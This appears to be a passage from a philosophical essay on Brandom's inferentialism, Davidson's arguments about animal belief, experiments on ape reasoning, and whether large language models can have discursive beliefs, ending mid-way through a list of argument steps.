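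The system shows that content defined by inference can behave in an orderly way, but it doesn't explain where *I* comes from. In a conversation, *I* has to come from how people keep score. *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) connects such content to scorekeeping by noting that Brandom relies on the fact that inferring is something people do. Brandom therefore hopes to base a theory of meaning on what follows from what and what excludes what, rather than on truth and reference, as most theories do.

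Another difficulty is explaining how people understand sentences they have never heard before, apparently by combining the meanings of familiar words. *Brandom's Burdens* (Fodor and Lepore, 2001) makes this a central issue for Brandom's view. Suppose that the shop has already sold every red ball. C, who knows this, will infer from "that's a red ball" that it isn't for sale, but nobody could reach that conclusion by combining what follows from "red" with what follows from "ball". So either this inference isn't part of what "red ball" means, and Brandom needs some way to exclude it, or meanings don't combine as they seem to. The formal system calculates the role of "not red" from the role of "red", but it does this for whole sentences and doesn't explain how "red" and "ball" contribute to them.

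### Whether seeing and acting belong to meaning

So far every inference has led from sentences to sentences. But A judged that the ball was red by looking at it, not by inferring it from something A had already said, and someone who accepts that the food is in the left box may open the box. Inferentialists call the step from perceiving to claiming a language-entry move, and the step from claiming to acting a language-exit move. They disagree about whether these moves are part of what gives a sentence its meaning.

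Brandom distinguished three positions in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. Weak inferentialism is the view that a sentence must stand in inferential relations to have conceptual content, though its content may also involve other things. Strong inferentialism is the view that inferential relations, broadly understood, are sufficient for conceptual content. Most readers take this broad sense to include entry and exit moves. Hyper-inferentialism is the view that relations among sentences are sufficient by themselves. Brandom called himself a strong inferentialist, and most commentators have thought that hyper-inferentialism cannot account for words such as "red". Someone could apparently learn every connection between "red", "scarlet" and "coloured" and still have no idea which things to call red.

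Simonelli thinks that strong inferentialism, as most readers understand it, is circular. It needs a rule such as "anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say 'the ball is red'". But an inferentialist is committed to explaining what "red" means by giving the rules for using it, and this rule itself uses the word "red" to specify when the word applies. A theorist can keep the rule by giving up that commitment, as Michael Kremer does. He holds that the inferential and representational sides of content depend on each other and that neither reduces to the other. Simonelli does not object to this as a theory, but says that it is no longer inferentialism.

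His own solution is to move perception into what the scorekeepers say about one another. Applied to the ball, it goes like this:

- If the ball is red, the lighting is good and the ball is in front of A, then A is positioned to see that the ball is red.
- If A is also a capable perceiver of colours, then A sees that the ball is red.

Each step leads from sentences to a sentence, so A's eyesight enters the rules only as something people talk about. C's challenge at turn 3 fits this pattern, because C rejects the sentence "the lighting is good". Simonelli argues that Brandom understood the rules this way all along, whatever he called his view. When A reports the colour of the ball, A infers nothing, but B infers from A's report and A's reliability that the report has authority. B could draw a similar inference from the squawk of a well-trained parrot, but she would be using the parrot as an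 instrument, like a thermometer, because the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything.

The charge of circularity is weaker against the entry rule than against a dictionary that defines "red" as "the colour of red things". A child can learn to follow the rule by looking at red things and being corrected, without first understanding the word "red" in the statement of the rule. So the rule may describe the practice well enough even if it doesn't explain the concept to someone who lacks it. Simonelli's argument works against theorists who want the rule to provide that explanation, and he is right that Brandom usually does. But the argument doesn't show that people could use "red" as they do without seeing anything, since even on the hyper-inferentialist view, B has to find out somehow whether the lighting is good. The hyper-inferentialist view is still the one to consider for anything that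 can handle sentences but has no senses.

### What the words refer to

"The ball is red" is about a ball, and it is hard to see how relations among sentences could make it so. In a passage that Simonelli quotes, Timothy Williamson objects that an inferentialist who relied on those relations alone could not explain how words refer to things outside language. A community could accept every inference we accept, in the same words, but say "red" when looking at green things, "scarlet" when looking at emerald ones, "tomato" when looking at limes, and so on through the whole vocabulary. If inferences among sentences settled what words mean, "red" would mean the same for them as for us, yet they seem to be talking about green things when they use it.

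A strong inferentialist has an answer because, on that view, the meaning of "red" includes what people are looking at when they say it. Simonelli's additional inferences help much less. The other community also accepts that someone facing a red ball in good light is positioned to see that it is red, but its members say this about green balls. Simonelli could reply that the rules give the meaning of "red", and that what connects a community's practice of following them to particular objects is a separate question. But then meaning would not include what the words are about, which is a large part of what most people want a theory of meaning to explain.

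Brandom approaches reference by asking what speakers are doing when they say what someone is talking about. Suppose A says "the ball in the window is red", and B believes that this ball belongs to Dana, whom A has never heard of. B can keep A's description and say "A says that the ball in the window is red", or she can substitute a description she accepts and say "A says of Dana's ball that it is red". Philosophers call the second kind of report a *de re* ascription. It puts A's claim in a form that B can use, because if she trusts A, she can tell Dana that her ball is red. In Brandom's view, people talk about what claims are about because they need to use information from others whose beliefs differ from theirs.

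The same device is meant to solve a problem about communication. C infers "it isn't for sale" from "it's a red ball" and B doesn't. If every inference a speaker accepts helps determine what she means, B and C mean different things by that sentence and may never be discussing the same claim. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, explains that both defenders and critics of such theories usually look for a distinction between the inferences that determine a word's meaning and those that reflect other beliefs. Brandom refuses to draw one. On his account, B and C can communicate without accepting all the same inferences, as long as each can track the other's commitments and say in their own terms which things the other's claims are about.

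This also gives Brandom a way to separate truth from entitlement. Brandom stresses that we can criticise an assertion as false even if the speaker was entitled to make it. A may have been as careful as anyone could be in calling a ball red, though it turns out to be a white ball under a red lamp. When C reports A's claim, C distinguishes between what A thinks follows from it and what really follows, given the facts as C sees them. Every scorekeeper draws this distinction for everyone else, so none has to equate being right with having other people's approval.

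But B's report works only if her own words "Dana's ball" are already about a ball. Brandom has explained how people attribute aboutness to one another, but the objection was about how their words came to be about anything. He can reply that anyone who says what B's words are about is also keeping score, and that no one can ask from outside all scorekeeping. He is right about anyone who asks or answers the question, but B's words seem to be about the ball whether or not anyone says so.

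*Brandom Beleaguered*, by Fodor and Lepore, sets out the choice Brandom describes: either start with how a word picks out an object and build up to sentences, or start with whole sentences and work down. Brandom's opponents, who start with words, must explain how a word or an inner state gets attached to an object. Pereplyotchik's *Generative Linguistics Meets Normative Inferentialism* reports that Brandom doubts that anyone has done so. The dispute over what a frog's inner state represents gives him some support. However, John McDowell complains in *Motivating inferentialism* that the theory Brandom uses as a contrast is a straw man, so its failure does little to recommend Brandom's alternative. Brandom himself doubts that there are decisive arguments, at this level of abstraction, for any order of explanation.

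The community that calls limes "tomatoes" seems to show that content requires some contact with things, which favours strong inferentialism or Kremer's view over the view that inference among sentences is enough. But the contact need not be the speaker's own. A person who has been blind from birth can claim, on a friend's word, that the ball is red, draw the right conclusions and withdraw the claim when she hears about the lamp. Few people would deny that she is talking about the ball, although her claim is connected to its colour through her friend's eyes.

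## Whether animals without language have beliefs

A chimpanzee can see a ball but, unlike a blind person, takes no part in conversations about its colour. If beliefs get their content from giving and asking for reasons, as Brandom holds, then the chimpanzee cannot believe that the ball is red, or that the food is in the left box. This is a strong conclusion to base on a theory about sentences. The American philosopher Donald Davidson reached it by a different argument, which starts from what is required to have any belief.

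### Davidson's argument

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson defended the thesis that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it can interpret someone else's speech. He returned to it in *Rational Animals* (1982). He used "thought" for every state with propositional content, so the thesis covers wanting and fearing as well as believing. It does not make thinking a kind of silent talking, and it allows that people have thoughts they can't find words for. Together the two essays rely on four premises:

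1. Beliefs come in networks, so nobody can believe one thing without believing many others.
2. The behaviour of an animal without language does not give its supposed beliefs the definite content that such a network would supply.
3. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which shows itself in the capacity for surprise.
4. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

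Davidson says that considerations like the first two suggest only that there could hardly be much thought without language. The third and fourth would prove that there could be none, though he admits his reasoning could be questioned at several points.

### The dog and the oak

Davidson borrowed his main example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks up at the branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching could correctly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

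Davidson asks what else the dog thinks. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight, and it may also be the tree the cat climbed the last time the dog chased it. We can't easily say whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or even how anyone would find out. Yet a belief presents its object under one description and not another. One could avoid the problem with a *de re* report, like the one B gave about Dana's ball, and say that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that this spares the speaker from choosing a description but still implies that the dog has one. And to think of the oak as a tree, the dog would need general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but if the dog had none of them, we would have no reason to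 say its belief was about a tree.

The premise about networks is plausible if it requires only a small network. A young child can believe that the cat is up the tree without knowing that trees need water, and the dog seems to have a small network of its own. It treats the oak as something that cats climb and dogs don't, and that will still be there after a run round the garden. If it saw the cat stroll across the lawn and went on barking at the oak, we would have reason to doubt that it ever had a belief about where the cat was. These expectations are coherent, though they fall well short of what even a child means by "tree".

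The second premise is weaker. In *Brandom and the brutes* (2018), Griffin points out that a specific belief need not be precise. Someone can believe that many people came to a meeting without having any view about how many. Roskies adds in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if all beliefs and sentences have definite content, it does not follow that beliefs require language, because something else might have definite content too. Fodor, for instance, thinks that creatures can have an inner language of thought without being able to speak. So the oak example shows at most that English sentences describe the dog's belief poorly, much as they do the frog's inner state.

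Attributing beliefs to dogs also helps us predict what they will do, but Davidson does not think this settles whether they have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might best explain a missile's path by supposing that it wanted to destroy a plane and believed that turning left would help. He would be justified but wrong. The better explanation is that engineers who wanted to destroy planes built the missile to move that way. Davidson grants that animals behave much more like people than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do.

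The missile shows that a useful attribution can be false. But we stop attributing a belief to the missile because we have a better explanation of its behaviour, and nobody has offered one for the dog's. Roskies thinks this is especially awkward for Davidson because, as an interpretationist, he held roughly that a creature has the beliefs that make best sense of its behaviour. He would have attributed beliefs to a silent person based on what she did.

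Hans-Johann Glock calls views like Davidson's "lingualism". In *Animal Minds*, he defines it as the claim that animals lack beliefs, desires and intentions because, on conceptual grounds, these require a public language. Lingualism is only one form of "differentialism", the view that animals and people differ in kind, which Glock contrasts with "assimilationism", the view that they differ by degree. Someone can therefore reject lingualism and still think that language makes a difference in kind. Glock himself proposes that an animal can have the thoughts that its behaviour could express, which limits what animals can think without implying that they think nothing. *Donald Davidson*, a set of lecture notes, mentions Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it but cannot expect him to beat it tomorrow. The remark fits Glock's proposal, because nothing the dog could do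 today would express the second expectation.

### Surprise and the concept of belief

Davidson supports his third premise with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. In his view, surprise, unlike being startled, requires a prior belief. It also involves noticing a contrast between what one believed and what turns out to be true. Noticing this contrast means having a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief.

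Davidson discusses a story by Donald Weiss about Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet who lives alone and has no language. Arthur finds a shiny metal, heats it, and finds it no easier to work than when it was cold. He paces about, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then jumps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his beliefs. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts. But given the fourth premise, Davidson has to deny that a creature without language could be surprised in this sense.

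Roskies replies with experiments on infants. Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, put a second toy behind the screen and then lowered the screen. The infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies concludes that surprise does not depend on language. If surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, that concept does not depend on language either.

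Davidson could answer that looking longer is a sign of being startled rather than surprised. A mechanism could compare an expected scene with the actual one and prolong looking whenever they differ, without classifying the expectation as anyone's belief. This is a fair answer about the infants, but it weakens the third premise, because the more surprise involves, the less reason there is to think that every believer must be capable of it. A chimpanzee that leaves the empty box need not think that it was wrong before. Roskies makes the related point that having beliefs about one's own beliefs presupposes already having beliefs.

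Young children are a further problem for Davidson. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) describes the "Sally-Anne task", which psychologists often use to test for a mature concept of belief. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, another doll called Anne moves it to her own box, and the child has to indicate where Sally will think the marble is. According to Roskies, most developmental psychologists hold that children lack the mature concept of belief until they are about four. Yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and few people would deny that they have beliefs. If the concept of belief is what this task measures, the third premise is false.

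Roskies thinks Davidson's argument seems good because readers shift between two meanings of "concept of belief". In the third premise they take it to mean a grasp that things may not be as one thinks they are, and in the fourth they take it to mean something stronger, like a theory of other minds. She seems right, because at least one of the premises loses most of its appeal if the phrase has the same meaning throughout.

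### Whether apes can recognise a false belief

Davidson supports the fourth premise with an idea he called triangulation. The lecture notes explain it with two small monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each has learned to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion. One day, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey can see both the lion and the wrong response, so it has an example of a mistake. A monkey on its own could make the same error and suffer for it, but could never recognise it as an error.

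Roskies objects that triangulation does not require speech and could rely on some other joint activity. The monkeys in the story support her objection, since they only scream and climb. Near the end of *Rational Animals*, Davidson conceded that he did not know how to show that communication is the only way to arrive at the contrast between belief and truth. Experiments could therefore test the fourth premise, since an animal without language that could attribute a false belief to someone else would be a counterexample.

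In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. In one, a man watches a figure in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. The man goes away, and the figure then leaves the scene. An eye-tracker recorded where the apes looked when the man returned to search, before he acted. They tended to look at the haystack where he would wrongly expect the figure to be, though they had seen it leave. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that the method came from research on infants who could not yet talk.

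*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) examined what apes do instead of where they look. A person tries to open a box that no longer contains the object he put there. If he saw someone move the object, he presumably wants to open the box for some other reason, but if he was away, he presumably wants the object, and the ape can help by opening the other box, where the object is now. As a group, the apes distinguished the two situations.

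Several explanations of such results do not credit apes with a concept of belief. Cecilia Heyes suggested that the movements and colours in the films might guide the apes' eyes through ordinary attention and memory. But Krupenye and colleagues found that apes did not anticipate in the same way when moving shapes replaced the actors. Apes might also have learned a rule that people search where they last saw a thing. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues gave apes experience with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, it was opaque for some apes and see-through for others. The apes then watched a man behind a barrier that looked the same, and only those who had found theirs opaque expected him to be mistaken. A rule about visible behaviour does not easily explain this difference, because both groups watched the same behaviour.

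The experimental results also have a more modest explanation. Butterfill and Ian Apperly have described how a creature could keep track of where others last encountered an object, and use this to predict what they will do, without thinking of them as taking something to be true. An earlier study by Kaminski, Call and Tomasello also concluded that chimpanzees know what others know but not what they believe. So the experiments cast doubt on the fourth premise but don't refute it. If the modest explanation is correct, Davidson may be right that the full concept of belief needs language, but he would still need the third premise to conclude that apes have no beliefs.

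### Choosing by exclusion and weighing evidence

An animal might have beliefs and use them in inferences even if it never thinks about belief. In 2004 the psychologist Josep Call gave 30 great apes of four species a choice between two cups, one of which contained food. In some trials he let them see inside only the empty cup, or shook only that cup. As a group, the apes then chose the other cup. Control tests made it unlikely that they were just drawn to noisy cups or put off by silent ones. The apes seem to have reasoned that the food was in one of the two cups, that it wasn't in the first, and that it must therefore be in the second.

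However, an ape that merely avoided cups it had found empty would make the same choice, because only one other cup was left. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey separated the two explanations in experiments with young children. They used two pairs of cups, hid one reward in each pair, and showed that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must then contain a reward, while either cup in the second pair might not. A child who only avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer any of the remaining three. Children aged three and over favoured the cup that had to contain a reward, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not, even though they could succeed with two cups. Success with two cups therefore doesn't show that an ape uses "it isn't in this one" as a premise.

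Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues published a more demanding set of experiments, "Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs", in *Science* in 2025. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds* describes five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, a chimpanzee received evidence that food was in one container and chose, then received evidence for the other container and chose again. Seeing the food was strong evidence, and hearing it rattle was weak evidence. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract about this work, gives the results for the first two experiments, each with 15 animals. The chimpanzees were more likely to change their choice when the weak evidence came first (p < .001 in both, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments).

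A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched every time, so that habit cannot explain the difference. One that always followed the most obvious clue would have behaved much as these chimpanzees did, but according to SciTechDaily, the researchers used computer models of the choices to rule out both explanations. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* says that the animals "almost always" chose as a model of rational choice predicted, but Nautilus gives a lower figure, with rational choices two or three times as common as other choices.

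The most interesting experiment in *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* tested whether 22 chimpanzees would change their choice of location after the evidence for it was weakened. In the sound version, a chimpanzee heard something rattle and chose that location. The experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. In the sight version, the chimpanzee chose a location after seeing food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it, so that the animal might have seen only the picture, or a fully transparent screen. The chimpanzees switched locations significantly more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (p < .001), even though neither the stone nor the picture was evidence that the food was in the other location. The effect was about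 the same for sight and sound.

### Responding to reasons and treating them as reasons

Jan Engelmann, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that this behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that reflective responsiveness to reasons means being aware of why one holds a belief, and that changing one's mind when that reason is defeated is evidence of this awareness.

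A simple calculation shows why this may go too far. Suppose that before the rattle the food is equally likely to be in either box, that there is a one in ten chance of a stone in the first box whether or not the food is there, and that the box rattles if it contains either. Then:

- The chance of a rattle is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.55.
- After a rattle, the chance that the food is in the first box is 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91.
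- Once the stone turns up, it would have made the noise anyway, so the chance falls back to 0.5.
- A leaf makes no noise, so it leaves the chance at 0.91.

With the chance back at 0.5, the chimpanzee has no more reason to stay than to switch. All these figures are about what is in the box, not about the chimpanzee's beliefs or whether it had a good reason for them. A chimpanzee that kept track of what causes rattles could behave as these did without thinking about its own thinking.

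Unlike the earlier experiments, this one shows that the chimpanzee remembers what its choice was based on and gives up the choice when that basis fails. If it had remembered only the conclusion that the food was in the first box and forgotten the rattle, it would have had no reason to treat a stone differently from a leaf. This is more than responding to evidence as it arrives, but it falls short of treating the rattle as a reason, which would involve considering whether a rattle is a good reason to expect food. One sign of that would be a chimpanzee checking for stones before relying on a rattle. Another would be a chimpanzee drawing its partner's attention to the stone to change the partner's mind.

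Another experiment in the conference abstract comes closer to the social side of reason-giving. A chimpanzee chose a location with or without evidence, then watched a competitor choose the opposite one. It could tell whether the competitor had evidence, even if it could not see what that evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when they had no evidence and the competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round. This resembles the way a scorekeeper treats one speaker as entitled to a claim and another as not. But the result is only just significant (p = .043), and the comparison varies both the chimpanzee's evidence and the competitor's. A chimpanzee that noticed only its own lack of evidence would also have switched more often in the first case.

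Griffin thinks that scorekeeping of a sort may not need language. He cites James Gould's experiment with honeybees, which Gould trained to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When they danced to report its position, no other bees followed. When Gould towed the platform to the far shore, the returning bees recruited many others. The bees in the hive may have understood the first dance but not believed that there was food in the middle of a lake, though Griffin does not insist on this reading. His main argument is that inferentialists need not restrict content to language users, because a dog's belief about where a rabbit is can also serve as a premise for what the dog goes on to believe and do. He accuses Brandom of confusing the conditions for ascribing a belief, which may include language, with the conditions for having one. He adds that experienced hunters often cannot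 explain what they are doing, so being good at something is different from being good at giving reasons for it.

Griffin makes a good case that inferential role can exist without conversation. But in the scorekeeping account, commitment and entitlement also explain how a speaker can be answerable for consequences she has not noticed, and what she does when she withdraws a claim. Griffin leaves open how much of that account would remain if it covered animals. The hunter also differs from the dog because someone can ask him why he went left and expect him to try to answer.

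Susan Hurley's *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003) takes a middle position, arguing that an animal can act for reasons of its own even if it can use them only in a particular setting. For example, an animal might work out from two encounters that one rival outranks another but be unable to make the same kind of inference about food. Its rationality would then come in islands, and experiments by Sarah Boysen suggest how narrow these can be. Her chimpanzees had to point to one of two dishes of sweets, and received whatever was in the other dish. They kept pointing to the larger amount and so got the smaller one. They did much better when Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals they had learned.

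Hurley's view fits the evidence better than the view that animals have no reasons or the view that they reason as people do. The stone and the apple picture had similar effects, so the chimpanzees' understanding that evidence can be undermined isn't limited to one sense. But every choice was about where to find food, so the experiments don't show that chimpanzees could apply this understanding to anything else.

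### Addition or transformation

If chimpanzees do have beliefs, human beliefs may still be of a different kind. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2016), the philosopher Matthew Boyle distinguishes two views of how human and chimpanzee beliefs might be related. He writes about the capacity to reflect on reasons, but the distinction also applies to language if that capacity comes with language.

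On an additive view, a person perceives and wants things much as a chimpanzee does, but can also monitor and correct her perceptions and desires. On a transformative view, which Boyle favours, having that ability changes what perceiving, wanting and believing are. If a friend asks her whether she believes the food is in the left box, she usually thinks about the food and the keeper and makes up her mind, rather than inspecting herself for a state that is pushing her to the left. Making up her mind about the food settles what she believes. On this view, a chimpanzee can have beliefs too, but they don't depend on its own answer to a question.

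Boyle objects that the additive view separates a person from her own beliefs. If belief merely happened in her, as it might in an animal, she could only observe it and try to influence it, much as she might with someone else's belief. Some human beliefs seem to be like that. A nervous passenger may judge that flying is safe but keep gripping the armrest. An additive theorist can say that belief and reflective judgement are normally separate in this way, and that we notice only when they conflict. Boyle can reply that the passenger is unusual because we expect her judgement to settle what she believes. Both sides can accept the experiments on apes fairly easily, since a capacity that language transforms in people must have existed in some other form before.

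This makes it hard to settle by experiment whether purposive and discursive intentionality differ in kind. The additive view suggests that people share belief itself with chimpanzees, and that talk is an extra. The transformative view suggests that they share only something more general, of which animal belief and human belief are two forms. Both views, however, concern what reason-giving does for a creature that already perceives and wants things, so neither directly covers a speaker that was never such a creature.

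## Turning the distinction into a test for language models

A language model did not start out as an animal, so a test for it has to begin with reason-giving itself, not with what language added to an animal's life. Brandom's account suits this purpose. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that it puts the norms of language before states of mind, so we can apply it to a model without first settling whether the model has intentions.

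The account suggests that a system has discursive beliefs if it can do six things with its claims. The table applies these tests to a model given a written story in which a keeper puts food in the left box.

| Ability | What to try | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assert | Ask where the food is, in several wordings. | The answer changes with the wording, or stays "left" when the story leaves the matter open. |
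| Follow out consequences | Ask what a thief who took only the right-hand box would get. | It manages only consequences that people often write down next to such a sentence. |
| Notice incompatibilities | Much later, mention in other words that both boxes are empty. | It accepts this and still says that the food is in the left box. |
| Defend | Ask how it knows. | It cites a line that is not in the story. |
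| Withdraw for good reason | Say that the keeper has moved the food. In a separate trial, say only "I disagree". | It gives way both times or neither time. |
| Keep score | Add that Ann saw the keeper and says "left", that Ben guessed "right", and that the keeper then moved the food to the right. Ask who had good grounds and who is correct. | It cannot separate Ann, who had good grounds and is wrong, from Ben, who had none and is right. |

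The tester has to invent new cases, because any published puzzle may be in the model's training text. She also has to set the pass mark beforehand, and it should be below perfection, since people contradict themselves and defend claims badly. The parrot fails at the first question about its sentence. The chimpanzee fails too, because every part of the test requires language, but this shows only that it has no discursive beliefs. It may still have beliefs of the kind that led it to the left box.

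Passing the test would not show which beliefs a system has, because a liar can assert, defend and even withdraw a claim she never believed. To find out what she believes, we look at how she acts when she isn't defending anything, such as which box she opens when she thinks she is alone. The tester should likewise also check whether a model relies on the claim in tasks that don't ask about it.

### Ability and status

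In many countries, a lease binds an adult who signs it without reading it, but not a fifteen-year-old who signs it and understands every clause. A person can therefore have the ability to understand a lease without the status of being answerable for it, and vice versa.

The test for discursive belief can also be read in two ways. On the ability reading, a model that passes has discursive beliefs, because having them is simply being able to do these things with a claim. On the status reading, the model has only behaved like someone with discursive beliefs. To have them, it would also have to be answerable for what it says, so that people could rightly hold it to its claims and blame it for careless ones. Brandom's account includes both ability and status, since scorekeeping is a skill, while commitment and entitlement are statuses.

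Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's semantics to defend something close to the ability reading. He argues that an AI system belongs in the space of reasons if it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs, and that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks doesn't stop systems built on them from being rational agents. Sambrotta (2026) disagrees in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but argues that they don't assert anything because they lack the standing that assertion requires.

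### Following a rule and fitting a pattern

Sambrotta summarises and extends the paper named in his title, which bases its case against models on an argument that Brandom developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008, 1012. Her numbers up to 1000 fit the rule "add two", but they also fit "add two up to 1000 and four after that", so they cannot settle whether 1004 is a mistake. Whatever she writes will fit some pattern, so if following a rule only meant fitting a pattern, nobody could ever break a rule.

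Brandom uses the name "regularism" for the view that following a rule is nothing more than behaving regularly. The obvious alternative, that the pupil consults a statement of the rule at each step, leads to the regress of rules that Okrent also discusses. Brandom instead argues that 1004 is a mistake because the pupil takes part in a practice whose members treat some continuations as right and others as wrong.

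The argument about language models then runs as follows:

1. A claim has content only if some inferences from it are correct and others are incorrect.
2. No regularity in behaviour can by itself make an inference correct or incorrect.
3. Inferences are correct or incorrect because of a practice whose members treat one another as committed and entitled.
4. Training gives a model regularities in which words go with which, and no place in such a practice.
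5. So a model's outputs can fit the pattern of good inference, but the model does not grasp the content of any claim.

Sambrotta stresses that the norms a model does master are of a different kind. Many people have written, falsely, that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. A system whose only standard is how likely the text is does well when it completes "a goldfish remembers things for" with "three seconds". Nothing in the statistics of the text marks this answer as a mistake, though it is one by the standards of people who give reasons.

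The second premise is convincing, but it applies to people as well as models. The activity of a person's nerve cells also fits regularities, and those regularities don't settle what she ought to say next any more than a model's do, yet nobody concludes that she isn't following rules. The premise shows that regularities are not enough for rule-following, but a system can have regularities and something more. So it makes little difference to the argument that a model's regularities are statistical. To infer from this that the model only reproduces statistics would come close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The argument therefore depends on the second half of the fourth premise, that a model has no place in the practice.

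### Correction in childhood and in training

Sambrotta supports that premise by comparing models with children. A child learns to talk among people who treat what she says as right or wrong. He thinks that when they correct her, they treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. He accepts that developers correct models too, but thinks the result remains statistical.

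Arai and Tsugawa describe how people's rankings of a model's answers become a correction. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that agrees with the rankings, by making the following quantity as small as possible on average:

*Loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer)*

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other answer 1, the loss is about 0.31. If it swaps those scores, the loss is about 1.31. Training reduces the loss, which pushes the reward model to agree with the people. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

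This is correction of a sort, because people judge some answers better than others and the model changes as a result. But a rater may rank an answer lower because it is false, rude or rambling, and the reward model reduces all of this to a single number. By contrast, a parent who says "no, that's a cow" tells the child what was wrong. Arai and Tsugawa think that feedback training gives models a normative dimension, and they use this claim to support a theory on which truth for a model is a kind of consensus. That theory fits poorly with Brandom's account, on which a claim can be false however many people approve of it.

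Still, the comparison with children helps the model's case more than Sambrotta allows. A one-year-old who points at a cow and says "dog" doesn't know that she has committed herself to anything. Her parents treat the word as a claim anyway and correct it, and eventually she corrects herself and then other people. If learning works as Sambrotta describes, people treat the child as answerable before she really is. Sambrotta has a point about the training, since a rater who compares two texts may not treat either as something anyone said. But users treat a chatbot much as the parents treat the child. They object to what it said, ask for its reasons and complain when it contradicts itself.

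A better contrast is how long a correction lasts. Frankish notes that a model doesn't update its inner architecture in light of its conversations. The chatbot program stores the conversation so far and feeds all of it back to the model with each new message. When a model withdraws a claim, the withdrawal is held in that stored text, and unless the developers have added some form of memory, the model may make the same claim to the next user. A child who has learned about cows, by contrast, still knows about them the following week. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related argument that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users enter but do not reflect on the norms they act on and change course accordingly. The loss of corrections is a real limit on a model's ability to withdraw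 claims, but people with severe amnesia lose their corrections too, and we don't usually say that they believed nothing during the conversation.

### Whether any behaviour could count

The status reading takes its purest form in the work of the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only one side of a conversation between a person and a model carries any norms. He gives three conditions that define the asymmetry:

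- Only the receiver enforces correctness.
- Only human participants are accountable.
- What an output counts for in practice depends entirely on whether people take it up.

He uses this to reinterpret "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods, as fluent text without entitlement rather than a failure of reasoning. He also considers experiments in which models report their own internal states with some success. He accepts the results but says they show only causal connections between a state and a report. For him, a report becomes a commitment when the system making it has a place in a practice where others can challenge the system, sanction it and take away its entitlements. His criterion is thus "positional", and he acknowledges that no behaviour could meet it, however capable models become. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system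 such a position.

Two of the three conditions also seem to hold between people. Suppose a user misremembers the story about the boxes and the model quotes the line that proves her wrong. The model appears to have applied a standard to her claim. Fenoglio can reply that the quotation doesn't count as a correction until she accepts it. But she could also have ignored a friend who quoted the line, and the friend's objection would have made no practical difference. The accountability condition does distinguish the model from a person. If she loses money by trusting the model, people will blame her or the company that sells it, and hardly anyone will think the model owes her an apology.

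A criterion can be legitimate even if no behaviour can meet it. Driving well, for example, does not amount to having a licence, because an authority has to grant one. But we don't expect an authority to confer belief. If two systems would say and do the same things in every situation, and only one of them occupied a recognised position, it would be odd to conclude that only that one believed the food was in the left box. Fenoglio is concerned mainly with meaning and responsibility, and his criterion is much more plausible for responsibility.

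### Respect for the listener

Someone could also say what models lack without appealing to a position in society. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that they lack "discursive respect". A speaker has discursive respect for her partner if she is disposed to give his goal in the conversation its proper weight when she decides what to say, and to speak accordingly. If he wants to know where the food is, she tries to get it right for him. The argument has six steps:

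1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Anyone who can assert something can pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do.
5. Nobody can do that without being able to speak cooperatively.
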